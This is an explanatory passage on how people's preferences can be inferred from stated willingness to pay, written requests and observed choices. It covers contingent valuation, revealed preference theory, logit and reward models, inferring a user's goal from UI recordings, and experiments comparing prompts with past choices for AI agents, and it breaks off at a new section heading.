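The most structured way to ask people what they want is to ask how much they would pay for it. An answer in dollars can be compared with a price or added to other people's answers. But people tend to name larger sums when they don't have to pay them, which is called hypothetical bias. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) collected 28 studies that compared hypothetical with real payments for the same thing. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, but a few very large ratios raised the average to 2.6. A helper therefore can't safely apply a single correction factor to one person's answer.

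Real stakes reduce the problem if the rules make it in people's interest to answer honestly. The usual procedure dates from a 1964 paper by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. Joan names the most she would pay for a record, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is at or below her figure, she buys the record at the drawn price. Otherwise she buys nothing.

Suppose the record is worth $12 to her. If she says $20 and the price is $15, she pays $15 for something worth $12. If she says $8 and the price is $10, she misses a bargain. Her figure determines whether she buys but not how much she pays, so she can't do better than to say $12. People do not always see this, so experimenters often run practice rounds.

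Putting real money at stake does not fix every problem with asking people what they want. A person may pay to look generous if an interviewer is watching, and the form of a question can still affect the answer. In a series of experiments that began in the 1970s, psychologists offered people a nearly certain win of about $4 and a roughly three-in-ten chance of $16. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. The economists Grether and Plott (1979) suspected that the psychologists had run their experiments badly, so they repeated them with real money and careful controls, and found the same reversals. A helper who asks for a choice may therefore get the opposite ranking from one who asks the same person for a price.

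### The Exxon Valdez dispute

For some wants, researchers can't set up a real purchase to check how much people say they would pay. The best-known case followed the wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989. Fishermen could put a price on lost catches. But many Americans who would never go to Alaska also minded the damage, and nothing they bought or sold would show how much. Economists call the value these people placed on the Sound passive-use value.

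After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the State of Alaska hired Carson, Mitchell and colleagues to measure the public's loss by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a described change. Their 1992 study drew on 1,043 in-home interviews. Interviewers showed maps and photographs and described a plan for escort ships that would prevent another such spill over the next ten years. They asked whether people would vote for the plan if it cost their household a one-time tax of, for example, $30, then asked about a higher or lower amount. The median household would pay about $31. Multiplied by some 91 million households, that came to $2.8 billion. Exxon had by then settled the federal and state governments' civil claims for $900 million.

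Exxon funded research by critics of the method, and some of it was damaging. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in waste-oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Diamond and Hausman (1994) concluded that people in such surveys are mostly expressing approval of a good cause, and that their answers don't reflect preferences about how much is protected.

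The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency that had to write the rules on damages from oil spills, asked a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to settle whether the method was usable. In January 1993 the panel answered that it could give a court a reliable enough starting point for assessing damages, passive-use value included, under strict conditions. The main ones were these:

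- Interview a random sample of people, preferably face to face.
- Ask what they would pay to prevent a future accident, because the compensation people demand for a past one tends to be much higher.
- Put the question as a vote for or against a plan with a stated cost, and let people decline to vote.
- Describe the plan accurately, and remind people of undamaged places elsewhere and of other things they could do with the money.
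- Ask why they voted as they did, and check that they understood and believed the description.
- Show that the answers respond adequately to the size of the damage.
- Where a choice of design is open, take the one that gives the lower figure.

Asking the question as a vote serves much the same purpose as the random price in the record example. A person who thinks her vote might affect the result, and who values the plan at more than its cost, has no reason to vote against it.

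Defenders of contingent valuation thought that the bird study did not meet these conditions. Hanemann (1994) pointed out that Desvousges and colleagues had recruited people in shopping malls and described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. For anyone who thought in percentages, the three losses were small and rather similar. Hanemann added that people in better surveys usually do offer to pay more for larger benefits.

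The critics replied that offering somewhat more is not enough, because the amounts should also add up. What a person would pay for one part of a plan, plus what she would then pay for the rest, should equal what she would pay for the whole. Hausman was still unpersuaded in 2012, when he subtitled an article on the method *From Dubious to Hopeless*. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Bishop, Boyle and colleagues (2017) found that households would pay an average of $136 to prevent a smaller set of injuries and $153 to prevent a larger set. People offered more to prevent more damage, but only an eighth more, and there is no agreed way to say how much more they should have offered.

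The critics are probably right that such sums are too rough to treat as prices. But leaving passive-use value out of the calculation treats it as zero, and the survey is good evidence that the true figure is well above that. An individual helper is in an easier position than NOAA was, because the helper can test a stated price. If Joan says what she would pay for a direct flight, the helper can offer her one at that price and see whether she buys it.

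### Typing a request into a feed

Large social media companies have recently begun to let users write instructions for their feeds in their own words. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes these controls on Instagram and Threads, Engadget's *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?* (2026) covers those on YouTube, and Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) covers those on Facebook. X's version did not accept free text, according to Kumari's *X introduces Grok AI-powered 'Custom Timelines' for personalised feeds* (April 2026).

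| Service | What a user can enter | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Topics to see more or less of | Reels and Explore and, since June 2026, the main feed |
| Threads | A request for more or less of something, in a public post or privately | The feed, with private requests lasting one, three or seven days |
| YouTube | A free description, such as a subject or a mood | A separate saved feed, which expires after 30 days without use (US, English only) |
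| Facebook | A free description, or a comment on a particular post | Feed and Reels |
| X | A choice from more than 75 listed topics | A separate timeline for paying subscribers |

Free text can express things that a list of topics can't. In Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?*, researchers who built Bonsai, an experimental tool for making feeds from written descriptions, say that users could ask for posts that are funny or not depressing, which is very hard to do with keywords. Facebook has also added a form of clarifying question. When a user marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may ask what she liked or disliked about it.

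The companies still decide which requests to accept. The headline of *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) notes that Instagram's control does not let people ask for more posts from the accounts they follow, which is a very simple request.

There is little independent evidence that written requests change what people see. Meta says that Facebook's recommendations respond in real time, but offers no measurements. The most detailed outside account is *The prompt-driven feed leaves the labs* (2026) by 1492.vision, a commercial service that tracks Google Discover, the feed of articles in Google's apps. After following Discover's written-request feature for six months, the service reported that Google's system converts a sentence such as "less anxiety-inducing news" into instructions to show more or less of something, which take effect when the feed refreshes. It also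 reported that most of the articles that arrived this way had almost never circulated in Discover before. If that is right, the requests do bring up different material, though not necessarily what people asked for.

The record of older controls is a reason for caution about the written ones. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation recruited more than 20,000 volunteers to reject YouTube videos they did not want. It compared what YouTube then recommended to them with what it recommended to a control group whose rejections were never sent. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the written controls.

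Such a test would have to account for how soon these feeds mix words with behaviour. The News International's *YouTube custom feeds could finally fix your homepage* reports that videos someone watches in a custom YouTube feed count toward her watch history and so affect her other recommendations. Threads works similarly, and Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* quotes an explanation that engaging with the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. If Joan asks for fewer posts about celebrities but reads every one that still appears, her request expires within a week, while the record of what she read stays in the system.

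## Inferring tastes from behaviour

To infer what someone likes from what she has read, bought or skipped, an observer needs a rule for turning those choices into a ranking, and any such rule makes assumptions about her. Economists have worked out their rule most carefully for shopping, where prices and incomes show what else a person could have bought.

### What a purchase reveals

If Joan buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say that the first basket is revealed preferred to the second. Let x₁ be the basket she buys on one occasion and p₁ the prices she faces. The cost of the basket, p₁·x₁, is each price times the quantity she buys, added up. Her basket is revealed preferred to another basket y if

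p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·y,

and strictly revealed preferred if y would have cost less. In the strict case she could have bought y and had change left for a little more of something, so if she likes having more, she must like x₁ better than y.

The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions between two purchases. If x₁ is revealed preferred to a different basket x₂, then x₂ must not be revealed preferred to x₁. In symbols, if p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂, then p₂·x₂ < p₂·x₁.

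Suppose Joan and her neighbour each spend $5 on fruit in a week when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and another $5 in a week when the prices are swapped.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 (apples $1, pears $2) | Cost in week 2 (apples $2, pears $1) |
|---|---|---|
| Joan, week 1: 1 apple, 2 pears | $5 | $4 |
| Joan, week 2: 2 apples, 1 pear | $4 | $5 |
| Neighbour, week 1: 3 apples, 1 pear | $5 | $7 |
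| Neighbour, week 2: 1 apple, 3 pears | $7 | $5 |

Joan's purchases violate the weak axiom. In each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $4, so each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other. The neighbour's purchases are consistent, because in each week he could not afford the basket he bought in the other.

Two consistent purchases are weak evidence of a settled taste, though. A shopper might pick a random number of apples in week 1, from none to the five she can afford, and spend the rest of her money on pears. In week 2 she might pick a random number of pears and spend the rest on apples. If the shop sells fractions of a fruit, she contradicts herself only when she picks fewer than 1⅔ both times. That happens one time in nine, so eight in nine such shoppers would look as consistent as the neighbour.

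### Afriat's theorem

Contradictions can also run through a chain of several purchases, which the generalised axiom covers. If x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, x₂ to x₃, and so on up to x_K, then x_K must not be strictly revealed preferred to x₁. In symbols, no chain may have

p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂, p₂·x₂ ≥ p₂·x₃, …, and p_K·x_K > p_K·x₁.

Because only a strict preference at the end of the chain counts as a violation, a person may switch between baskets she likes equally.

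The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this axiom captures everything that maximising utility implies about a finite set of purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a short modern proof. The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them, meaning that no basket the person could afford had a higher utility than the one she bought. (Concave means, roughly, that extra amounts add less and less.) Both conditions hold exactly when someone can find a number u and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

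u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

Here u_t is the utility of the basket bought on occasion t, and λ_t is roughly how much utility one more dollar would have given her then.

In Joan's case, the other basket always costs $1 less than the one she buys. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂, so each basket would have to be worse than the other, which is impossible. For the neighbour, the other basket always costs $2 more. If both λs are 1, any two utilities that differ by no more than 2 satisfy the inequalities. His purchases are therefore consistent, but they do not show whether he prefers the apples, prefers the pears or likes both baskets equally.

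The theorem also assumes that people prefer having more to having less. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some such restriction, no set of purchases could be inconsistent, because a person who did not care what she got might buy anything.

### Measuring inconsistency

Real shoppers aren't perfectly consistent, so economists measure how far their purchases are from consistency. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) reports that most studies use Afriat's efficiency index. To compute it, economists shrink each budget by multiplying it by a factor e, so that x₁ counts as revealed preferred to y only if e × (p₁·x₁) ≥ p₁·y. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. When e is 0.8, Joan's $5 shrinks to $4, and the other basket, at $4, is no longer strictly cheaper, so her index is 0.8.

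The index does not show why Joan chose as she did, so it does not establish that she wastes a fifth of her money. She bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive, so she may have taken a high price as a sign of good fruit, or a guest may have asked for apples in the second week. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that the index can also miss a contradiction. Suppose Joan's second basket had been three apples and one pear, for $7. That basket would have cost exactly $5 in week 1, her whole budget, so shrinking that budget even slightly removes the comparison. Her index would be 1 even though her purchases would break the generalised axiom.

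A high index also doesn't show that the chooser has tastes. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applies the same test to GPT-3.5, a language model, with budgets for risk, time, food and sharing with others. According to Andrews, the model's average index exceeded 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. Few would conclude that GPT-3.5 has firmer tastes in food than people do. The tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews adds that a perfectly coherent chooser can still have terrible aims.

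### When choices are noisy

Joan sometimes skips a song she loves because the phone rings. Software that learns from behaviour therefore usually treats each choice as noisy evidence. A common approach is the logit model, the formula used earlier for airline tickets, in which the odds of choosing A over B are

P(A) / P(B) = e^(score of A − score of B),

so the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds.

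An analyst estimates the weights by working backwards from the choices. Suppose a traveller often chooses between a cheap ticket with a long layover and a direct ticket. When the direct ticket costs $300 more, she takes it half the time, so the layover must count as much as $300. When it costs only $150 more, she takes it 82% of the time. The logarithm of those odds, 82 to 18, is about 1.5, so the $150 drop in the price difference must be worth 1.5 points. This gives the weights in the earlier example, −0.01 for each dollar and −3 for a layover.

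Real choices rarely fit any set of weights exactly, so software estimates the weights under which a person's choices were most likely. It starts with a guess at the weights and calculates the probability of each choice she made. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and adjusts the weights until the total stops rising.

The size of the weights has no clear meaning on its own. If the traveller took the direct ticket 99% of the time when it cost $150 more and, as before, half the time when it cost $300 more, both weights would be about three times as large. That could mean she cares more about money and layovers, or that she chooses more carefully. But the ratio would still be $300 per layover, which is why economists can build money measures on this model.

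### Songs, routes and chatbot answers

Nobody can list the relevant features of Joan's recordings in advance, but a recommender system can estimate them along with the weights. A common design gives every listener and every song a short list of numbers. To score a song for a listener, the system multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds up the results. If Joan's numbers are (2, −1) and a song's are (1, 0.5), the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The system starts with random numbers and adjusts them for all its users at once, until the songs people replayed tend to outscore the ones they skipped. Songs that the same people replay end up with similar numbers. The system can then predict which songs Joan will like, even when neither she nor its engineers can describe her taste.

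Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to whole sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a numerical score for what happens, and a program learns behaviour that scores highly. The inverse version starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes how the field developed. Methods from the early 2000s looked for the reward under which a person's behaviour scored higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. Later methods mostly assumed that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to e^(its value), which is the logit model with courses of action in place of tickets. If Joan usually walks home through the park although the road is five minutes quicker, such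 a method infers that the park is worth more than five minutes to her.

Developers of language models use the formula too. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A separate model, called a reward model, then learns to give each answer a score r, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

fits the marks as well as possible. The developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. The marks are stated preferences, but the arithmetic is the same as for purchases.

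Pooling many people's choices can hide disagreement between them. If 60% of annotators pick the short answer over the long one, it scores about 0.4 higher. The gap would be the same whether every annotator slightly preferred short answers or 60% strongly preferred them and 40% strongly disliked them. In the second case, using one score for everybody would serve the 40% badly.

### What the person believed

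All these methods assume that the observer knows what the person thought she was choosing. Hausman shows why this matters in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) with the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he mistakenly believes Juliet is dead. An observer who knew only that Romeo could have had a life with Juliet and chose to die would wrongly conclude that he preferred death to life with her.

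A defender of revealed preference could reply that Romeo chose between death and life without Juliet, and preferred death. This seems right, but nobody could describe his options that way without knowing what he believed. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, concludes that one cannot infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has defended revealed preference theory against his wider critique. On either view, a helper who doesn't know what someone believes will still have difficulty inferring what they want from what they do. Joan, for example, ignored the $250 fare because she believed the airline had gone bankrupt.

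Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, discuss a gambler who accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next coin flip will differ from recent ones. After several heads, for example, she bets on tails for $8 when she could bet on heads for $10. It is much more plausible that she thinks tails is due than that she simply enjoys betting on tails. With these payoffs, that belief would explain her choice if she put the probability of tails above 5/9. Kőszegi and Rabin rule out the second explanation by assuming that a person's liking for money does not depend on how a coin lands, which few people would dispute but which does not come from observing her bets.

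### What the person could choose

The observer also has to know what options the person had. Hausman gives the example of someone who prefers bread to cereal for breakfast when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there is none. If a record lists what this person ate but not whether there was butter, his preferences will look erratic.

The logit model in particular predicts poorly when some options are near-copies of others. The economist Gérard Debreu made this point in 1960 with recordings of Debussy and Beethoven. Suppose Joan is equally likely to pick either composer, and a shop then adds a second, almost identical recording of the same Beethoven symphony. The three recordings have equal scores, so the model predicts that she will pick each a third of the time, and therefore Beethoven two-thirds of the time. She would probably still pick Debussy about half the time. More elaborate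 models allow for similar options, but analysts have to know or estimate which options are similar.

In a recommender system, the options a person sees depend on earlier guesses about them. If a service infers that Joan likes slow music and plays her little else, her listening record will consist mostly of slow music. She is like the players who never tried the good fruit because they underrated it at first. The service can test its guess by occasionally playing a song it predicts she will skip, although this may annoy her.

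### The same behaviour with the opposite aim

Suppose an observer knows everything Joan does, and also what she believes and what she could have chosen. Armstrong and Mindermann show that he still could not deduce her aims from this alone. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward R, which represents what a person is after, and a planner p, which turns that reward into actions and includes all her biases. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in each situation:

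p(R) = π.

The observer knows only π, the person's behaviour. If Joan plays slow records every evening, she might like them and pick what she likes, hate them and always pick what she hates most, or not care about music at all and play them by reflex.

The opposite aim always fits. For any planner p, define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with a reward R whatever p would do with −R. Then

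(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A rational Joan who likes slow records and a perfectly perverse Joan who hates them therefore do the same things in every situation.

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward lengthens the program only slightly in any reasonable programming language, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

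Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. The claim that Joan wants to do exactly what she does requires only a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For instance, researchers have found that people will pay more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of a person would have to specify how strongly such irrelevant numbers affect her, and for which goods. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the absurd explanations are simpler and call this a conjecture, so it is less secure than the result about reversed aims.

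Nobody seriously thinks that Joan hates her records, because choosing the worst one every evening would take great skill at ranking records, and people with that skill do not normally use it against themselves. But we know this from knowing about people in general, not from Joan's listening history. Economists rely on similar knowledge when they assume that shoppers want more, which rules out a shopper who does not care what she gets. The result is therefore no reason to give up on learning from behaviour, but it does mean that a system must start with some assumptions about people that it cannot get by watching them.

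### Adding assumptions, data or questions

Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They think humans must share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes.

The logit model makes the strong assumption that errors are random, so it gives wrong results when a person keeps repeating an error. If Joan forgets to cancel a gym membership and it renews twelve times, the model will count the renewals as strong evidence that she likes the gym. Some researchers have built models that estimate preferences together with a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning or giving in to temptation. These should do better when the person has that bias, but they may be no better at accounting for forgetfulness.

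More varied data can resolve many ordinary uncertainties. An observer could offer the neighbour both of his baskets at once and see which he takes. A travel site could tell Joan that the airline is still in business and see whether she then books the $250 fare. If the gambler stops betting on tails once someone explains that past flips don't affect the next one, she probably had a false belief rather than an odd taste. But more data cannot distinguish a person from her perverse counterpart, because the two behave identically in every experiment.

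Asking is often the quickest way to learn what a person knew. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people can settle the matter by judging their own rationality. They cite evidence that the order of questions affects what people say about their values, and that some people change their minds about which gamble is rational after hearing an argument. These doubts apply less to a factual question such as "Did you think the airline had gone bankrupt?" A perverse Joan might answer that question falsely too, so asking also depends on assuming that people usually mean what they say, which is safe in everyday life. A helper will probably do best to ask Joan what she knew and what else she considered, and then infer her tastes from what she chose.

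### Guessing an intention from a screen

In *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024), Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues at Google tested how well people and language models can guess what someone was trying to do on a website or phone. To build software agents, other researchers had recorded people carrying out written tasks. The Google team took these recordings, hid the task, showed the screens and the person's actions, and asked for a description of the goal.

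Two specialists in language processing each described the task shown in each of 50 web recordings and 50 Android recordings. A description counted as a match only if completing the task it described would also complete the original task, and vice versa. Berkovitch and colleagues tested two models in the same way, on about 100 recordings of each kind.

| Comparison | Web | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Human description matched the original task | 80% | 76% |
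| The two human descriptions matched each other | 81% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro's description matched the original task | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4's description matched the original task | 44% | 59% |

The Android column shows that observers can agree and still be wrong. When a person's task was to turn on the Wi-Fi and it was already on, the recording showed only a visit to the settings page, so annotators reasonably inferred that the person wanted to see the Wi-Fi settings. A company that checks its guesses about users by asking a second employee could easily overestimate how accurate those guesses are.

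In 72% of the web recordings, the original task and both human descriptions matched. In one that failed, the person's task was to book a "12-inch wheel truck". The only such truck on the list was also the cheapest, and both annotators wrote that the person wanted the cheapest truck. No model could have identified the size requirement from this recording, because nothing the person did showed that the size mattered. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well outperform them on other recordings.

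Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, tried to do the same job with a model small enough to run on a phone, so that the recordings could stay there. Their system first summarises each screen and action separately, discarding any guesses about the user's purpose. A second model then infers the goal from the summaries. On web tasks the system scored 0.752, against 0.730 for the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a measure that combines the share of stated details that were right with the share of true details that were found. Repeated scoring varied by about 0.016, so the lead is small, and on Android the two were level. The result is still useful because the small model costs far less to run.

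Cohen and colleagues suggest that 80% and 76% may be a practical upper limit for this task, because they take these to be the rates at which people's descriptions matched each other. In the original table, they are the rates at which people's descriptions matched the actual task. This makes them a better guide to how much a recording reveals, although they are rough because there were only 50 recordings of each kind.

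The figures probably overstate how well the method would understand ordinary users. Berkovitch and colleagues removed faulty recordings, including those in which the person had not completed the task. This excluded 17% of the Android examples and about 5% of the web ones. Real users also change their minds, get interrupted and work on several things at once. Every task had a definite end, so the tests do not show how well anyone can infer a taste like Joan's from a screen.

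Even for a simple errand, a wrong guess about the person's reason may go unnoticed at first. An assistant that learned "cheapest truck" from the recording would have booked the right truck that day, but unless it asked what size the person needed, it would make a mistake as soon as a different size became cheaper.

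## Telling an AI agent or showing it: which works better

An AI agent can learn what someone wants from written instructions or from a record of that person's past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tried both on the same people. Past choices worked slightly better on average, but participants were poor at predicting which would work better for them.

### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

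Ellis and Huang recruited American adults through Prolific between February and April 2026. They kept 267 of the 296 who finished, dropping six whose prompts were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs. Each participant first chose between two lotteries 13 times. In two of the pairs, one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average. Five pairs were hard to compare, and the other six were of a type where people often depart from the standard theory of rational choice.

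Participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their 13 choices while writing, and had to stay on the page for at least a minute. They then made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the earlier choices, another received the prompt, and each predicted the new choices. The bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, which could be the participant's own or an agent's. This gave participants a reason to choose carefully and write a useful prompt. They did not know that their new choices would serve as the test, so they had no reason to make those choices match the prompt.

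| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point lead of choices over prompts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Out of 13 questions, the agent given the choices got about 9.6 right, the one given the prompt 9.2, and one that knew nothing about the person 8.5. Most of the agents' success therefore came from knowing what people in general prefer. No agent could have scored 100%, because people are not perfectly consistent. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), whose lotteries Ellis and Huang reused, found that most people changed their answer at least once when the same hard question came up several times.

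An agent given two past choices did as well as one given a prompt, provided the choices came from the hard pairs or from the six pairs designed to catch departures from the theory. Two easy choices did worse, because nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way and the answer reveals little about the person. The agent's sophistication had little to do with the result, since a standard economic model, with one number for each person's risk aversion and a logit error term, predicted 75% of the new choices from the same 13 old ones.

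### Why the prompts did worse

Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Their main evidence is that prompts Claude wrote from each person's 13 choices predicted the new choices about as well as the 13 choices themselves did. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the prompts people wrote, and used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often.

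This shows that a written description can capture the preferences that choices reveal. It is weaker evidence that participants knew their preferences and failed to express them, because Claude may have described patterns they had never noticed. Some participants may also have been unwilling to write six times as much for a small bonus. Not all models write good descriptions. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote scored only 71%, no better than the prompts people wrote themselves. With Claude's prompts, GPT-5.4 reached 74%.

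A second piece of evidence is rather weak. Ellis and Huang report that the gap between the two agents "essentially closes" as a person's prompt becomes more like Claude's version. But similarity explains only about 1% of the variation in the gap, and their fitted line still predicts a gap of about eight points, or one question in 13, when the two prompts match perfectly.

The results for people who depart from the standard theory are more informative. Suppose a woman prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the theory her preference should not switch. The economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s that many people do switch. Her choices show the switch plainly, but to describe it she would have to write something like "I pay extra for certainty,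 but when nothing is certain I go for the bigger prize."

In the first 13 choices, each participant had four opportunities to switch in this way. Among those who never switched, the two agents scored about the same. For each switch a participant made, the prompt agent scored 4.1 points lower and the other agent 2.6 points lower. Choices therefore seem to help most when a person's preferences would take several clauses to explain.

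### Who should show and who should tell

The agent given the choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent given the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The true split may be more or less even, since one lucky guess out of 13 could move a participant from one group to another.

Before making their new choices, participants also decided which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that turned out better, which is not clearly above the 50% expected by chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do better, but those who chose the prompt agent were wrong on average. Those who chose the other agent were right on average but greatly overestimated its lead. Some of these mistakes were probably unavoidable, because the agents differed so little that luck decided many of the results.

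### What the test can't settle

Ellis and Huang judged both agents by the person's later choices, which favours the agent that learned from choices. Suppose a man always takes the lottery with the largest top prize because he doesn't bother to read the probabilities, but writes in his prompt that he wants the highest average payment. The agent that has seen his choices will repeat his habit and score well. The agent that follows his prompt will probably earn him more money but score badly. The experiment therefore shows which source better predicts what people do, but not which is better for them. Ellis and Huang acknowledge a version of this problem. They suggest studying cases where impatience or a wish to look good makes people's words and choices differ, and note that the person's true preferences may then be unclear.

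Lotteries are also unusually simple options. A few amounts and probabilities describe each one completely, and 13 old lotteries resemble 13 new ones. An agent could not learn from Joan's past flights that this time she has to arrive before her mother's party, so one sentence from her could easily be more useful than years of bookings. For music, the advantage of choices may well be larger than it was for lotteries, because she would probably have even more trouble describing her taste than the participants had describing their attitude to risk. Nobody has run the same comparison on flights or songs.

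### When the prompt and the choices disagree

Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both sources. They looked at the questions on which the two single-source agents had made different predictions, since an agent with both sources must match one of them. The predictions differed on 25% of questions with Claude and 28% with GPT-5.4. On those questions, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

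When the prompt and the choices conflicted, the choices were usually right. Each question had only two possible answers, so exactly one source was right in every conflict. With Claude, the two conflicted on about 25% of questions, and the agent with the choices scored about 3.4 points higher overall. The choices must therefore have been right in about 57% of conflicts and the prompt in about 43%, because 0.25 × (57 − 43) is roughly 3.4. The same averages imply that when the two sources agreed, they were right about 80% of the time. An agent that always followed the right source would have scored about 85%, although some of that would be luck.

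Ellis and Huang attribute the difference between the models to training. They write that Anthropic trains Claude on written principles that put a user's stated goals first, whereas OpenAI uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is based on people's comparisons of answers and does not favour stated goals in the same way. They did not test this explanation, so it is a guess. Testing it would require training the same model both ways, because Claude and GPT-5.4 differ in many other respects. The two percentages also come from different sets of questions, since each model had its own conflicts.

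The two papers that Ellis and Huang cite, both from 2022, give the explanation little support. The one on OpenAI's method is called *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and its whole purpose was to get models to do what people say. The one on Anthropic's method used written principles mainly to make models harmless. By the time of the experiment, OpenAI had written principles too, in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. Participants also knew they were writing for Claude, which may have made their prompts suit it better. The difference between the two models looks real, but its cause is unknown.

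### How developers want models to read a request

Both companies now tell their models to look for the aim behind a request without inventing one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, asks it to interpret what people want "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument changed.

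Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should attend to a person's deeper goals as well as her immediate request, and to standards she would not think to mention, such as keeping a program in the language she is already using. This should make Claude less likely to follow her instructions in a way she didn't want. The document also says Claude should respect her right to make her own decisions and give weight to her long-term wellbeing. Claude should not assume too much about what she "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

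OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage against both purely literal obedience and a model that "privately decides" what someone wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can say that she might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has made.

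The new Spec is more explicit than Anthropic's list about evidence from a user's past. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one example, in which a user comparing job offers once mentioned that she values predictable hours. The model may use this, as long as it states the assumption and lets her correct it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes another, in which a user has asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and order it if he confirms, but it should order cupcakes for his child's class without asking.

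These examples are sensible but fairly easy. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new ones, several considerations already support the answer, so they give little guidance on hard cases. For example, if the man orders a fondant every Friday for three months and confirms it each time, it isn't obvious whether he still wants the model to check.

For Joan's flight, the two documents would probably lead to the same behaviour. Clubic reports that under the new Spec an agent must keep to an agreed budget even when exceeding it would serve the user. So if Joan sets a limit of $300 and the only direct flight costs $310, the agent should tell her about it but not buy it. Anthropic's concern for unstated standards and for her right to decide supports the same behaviour. Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI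 model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

### Agents that recommend dearer options to richer people

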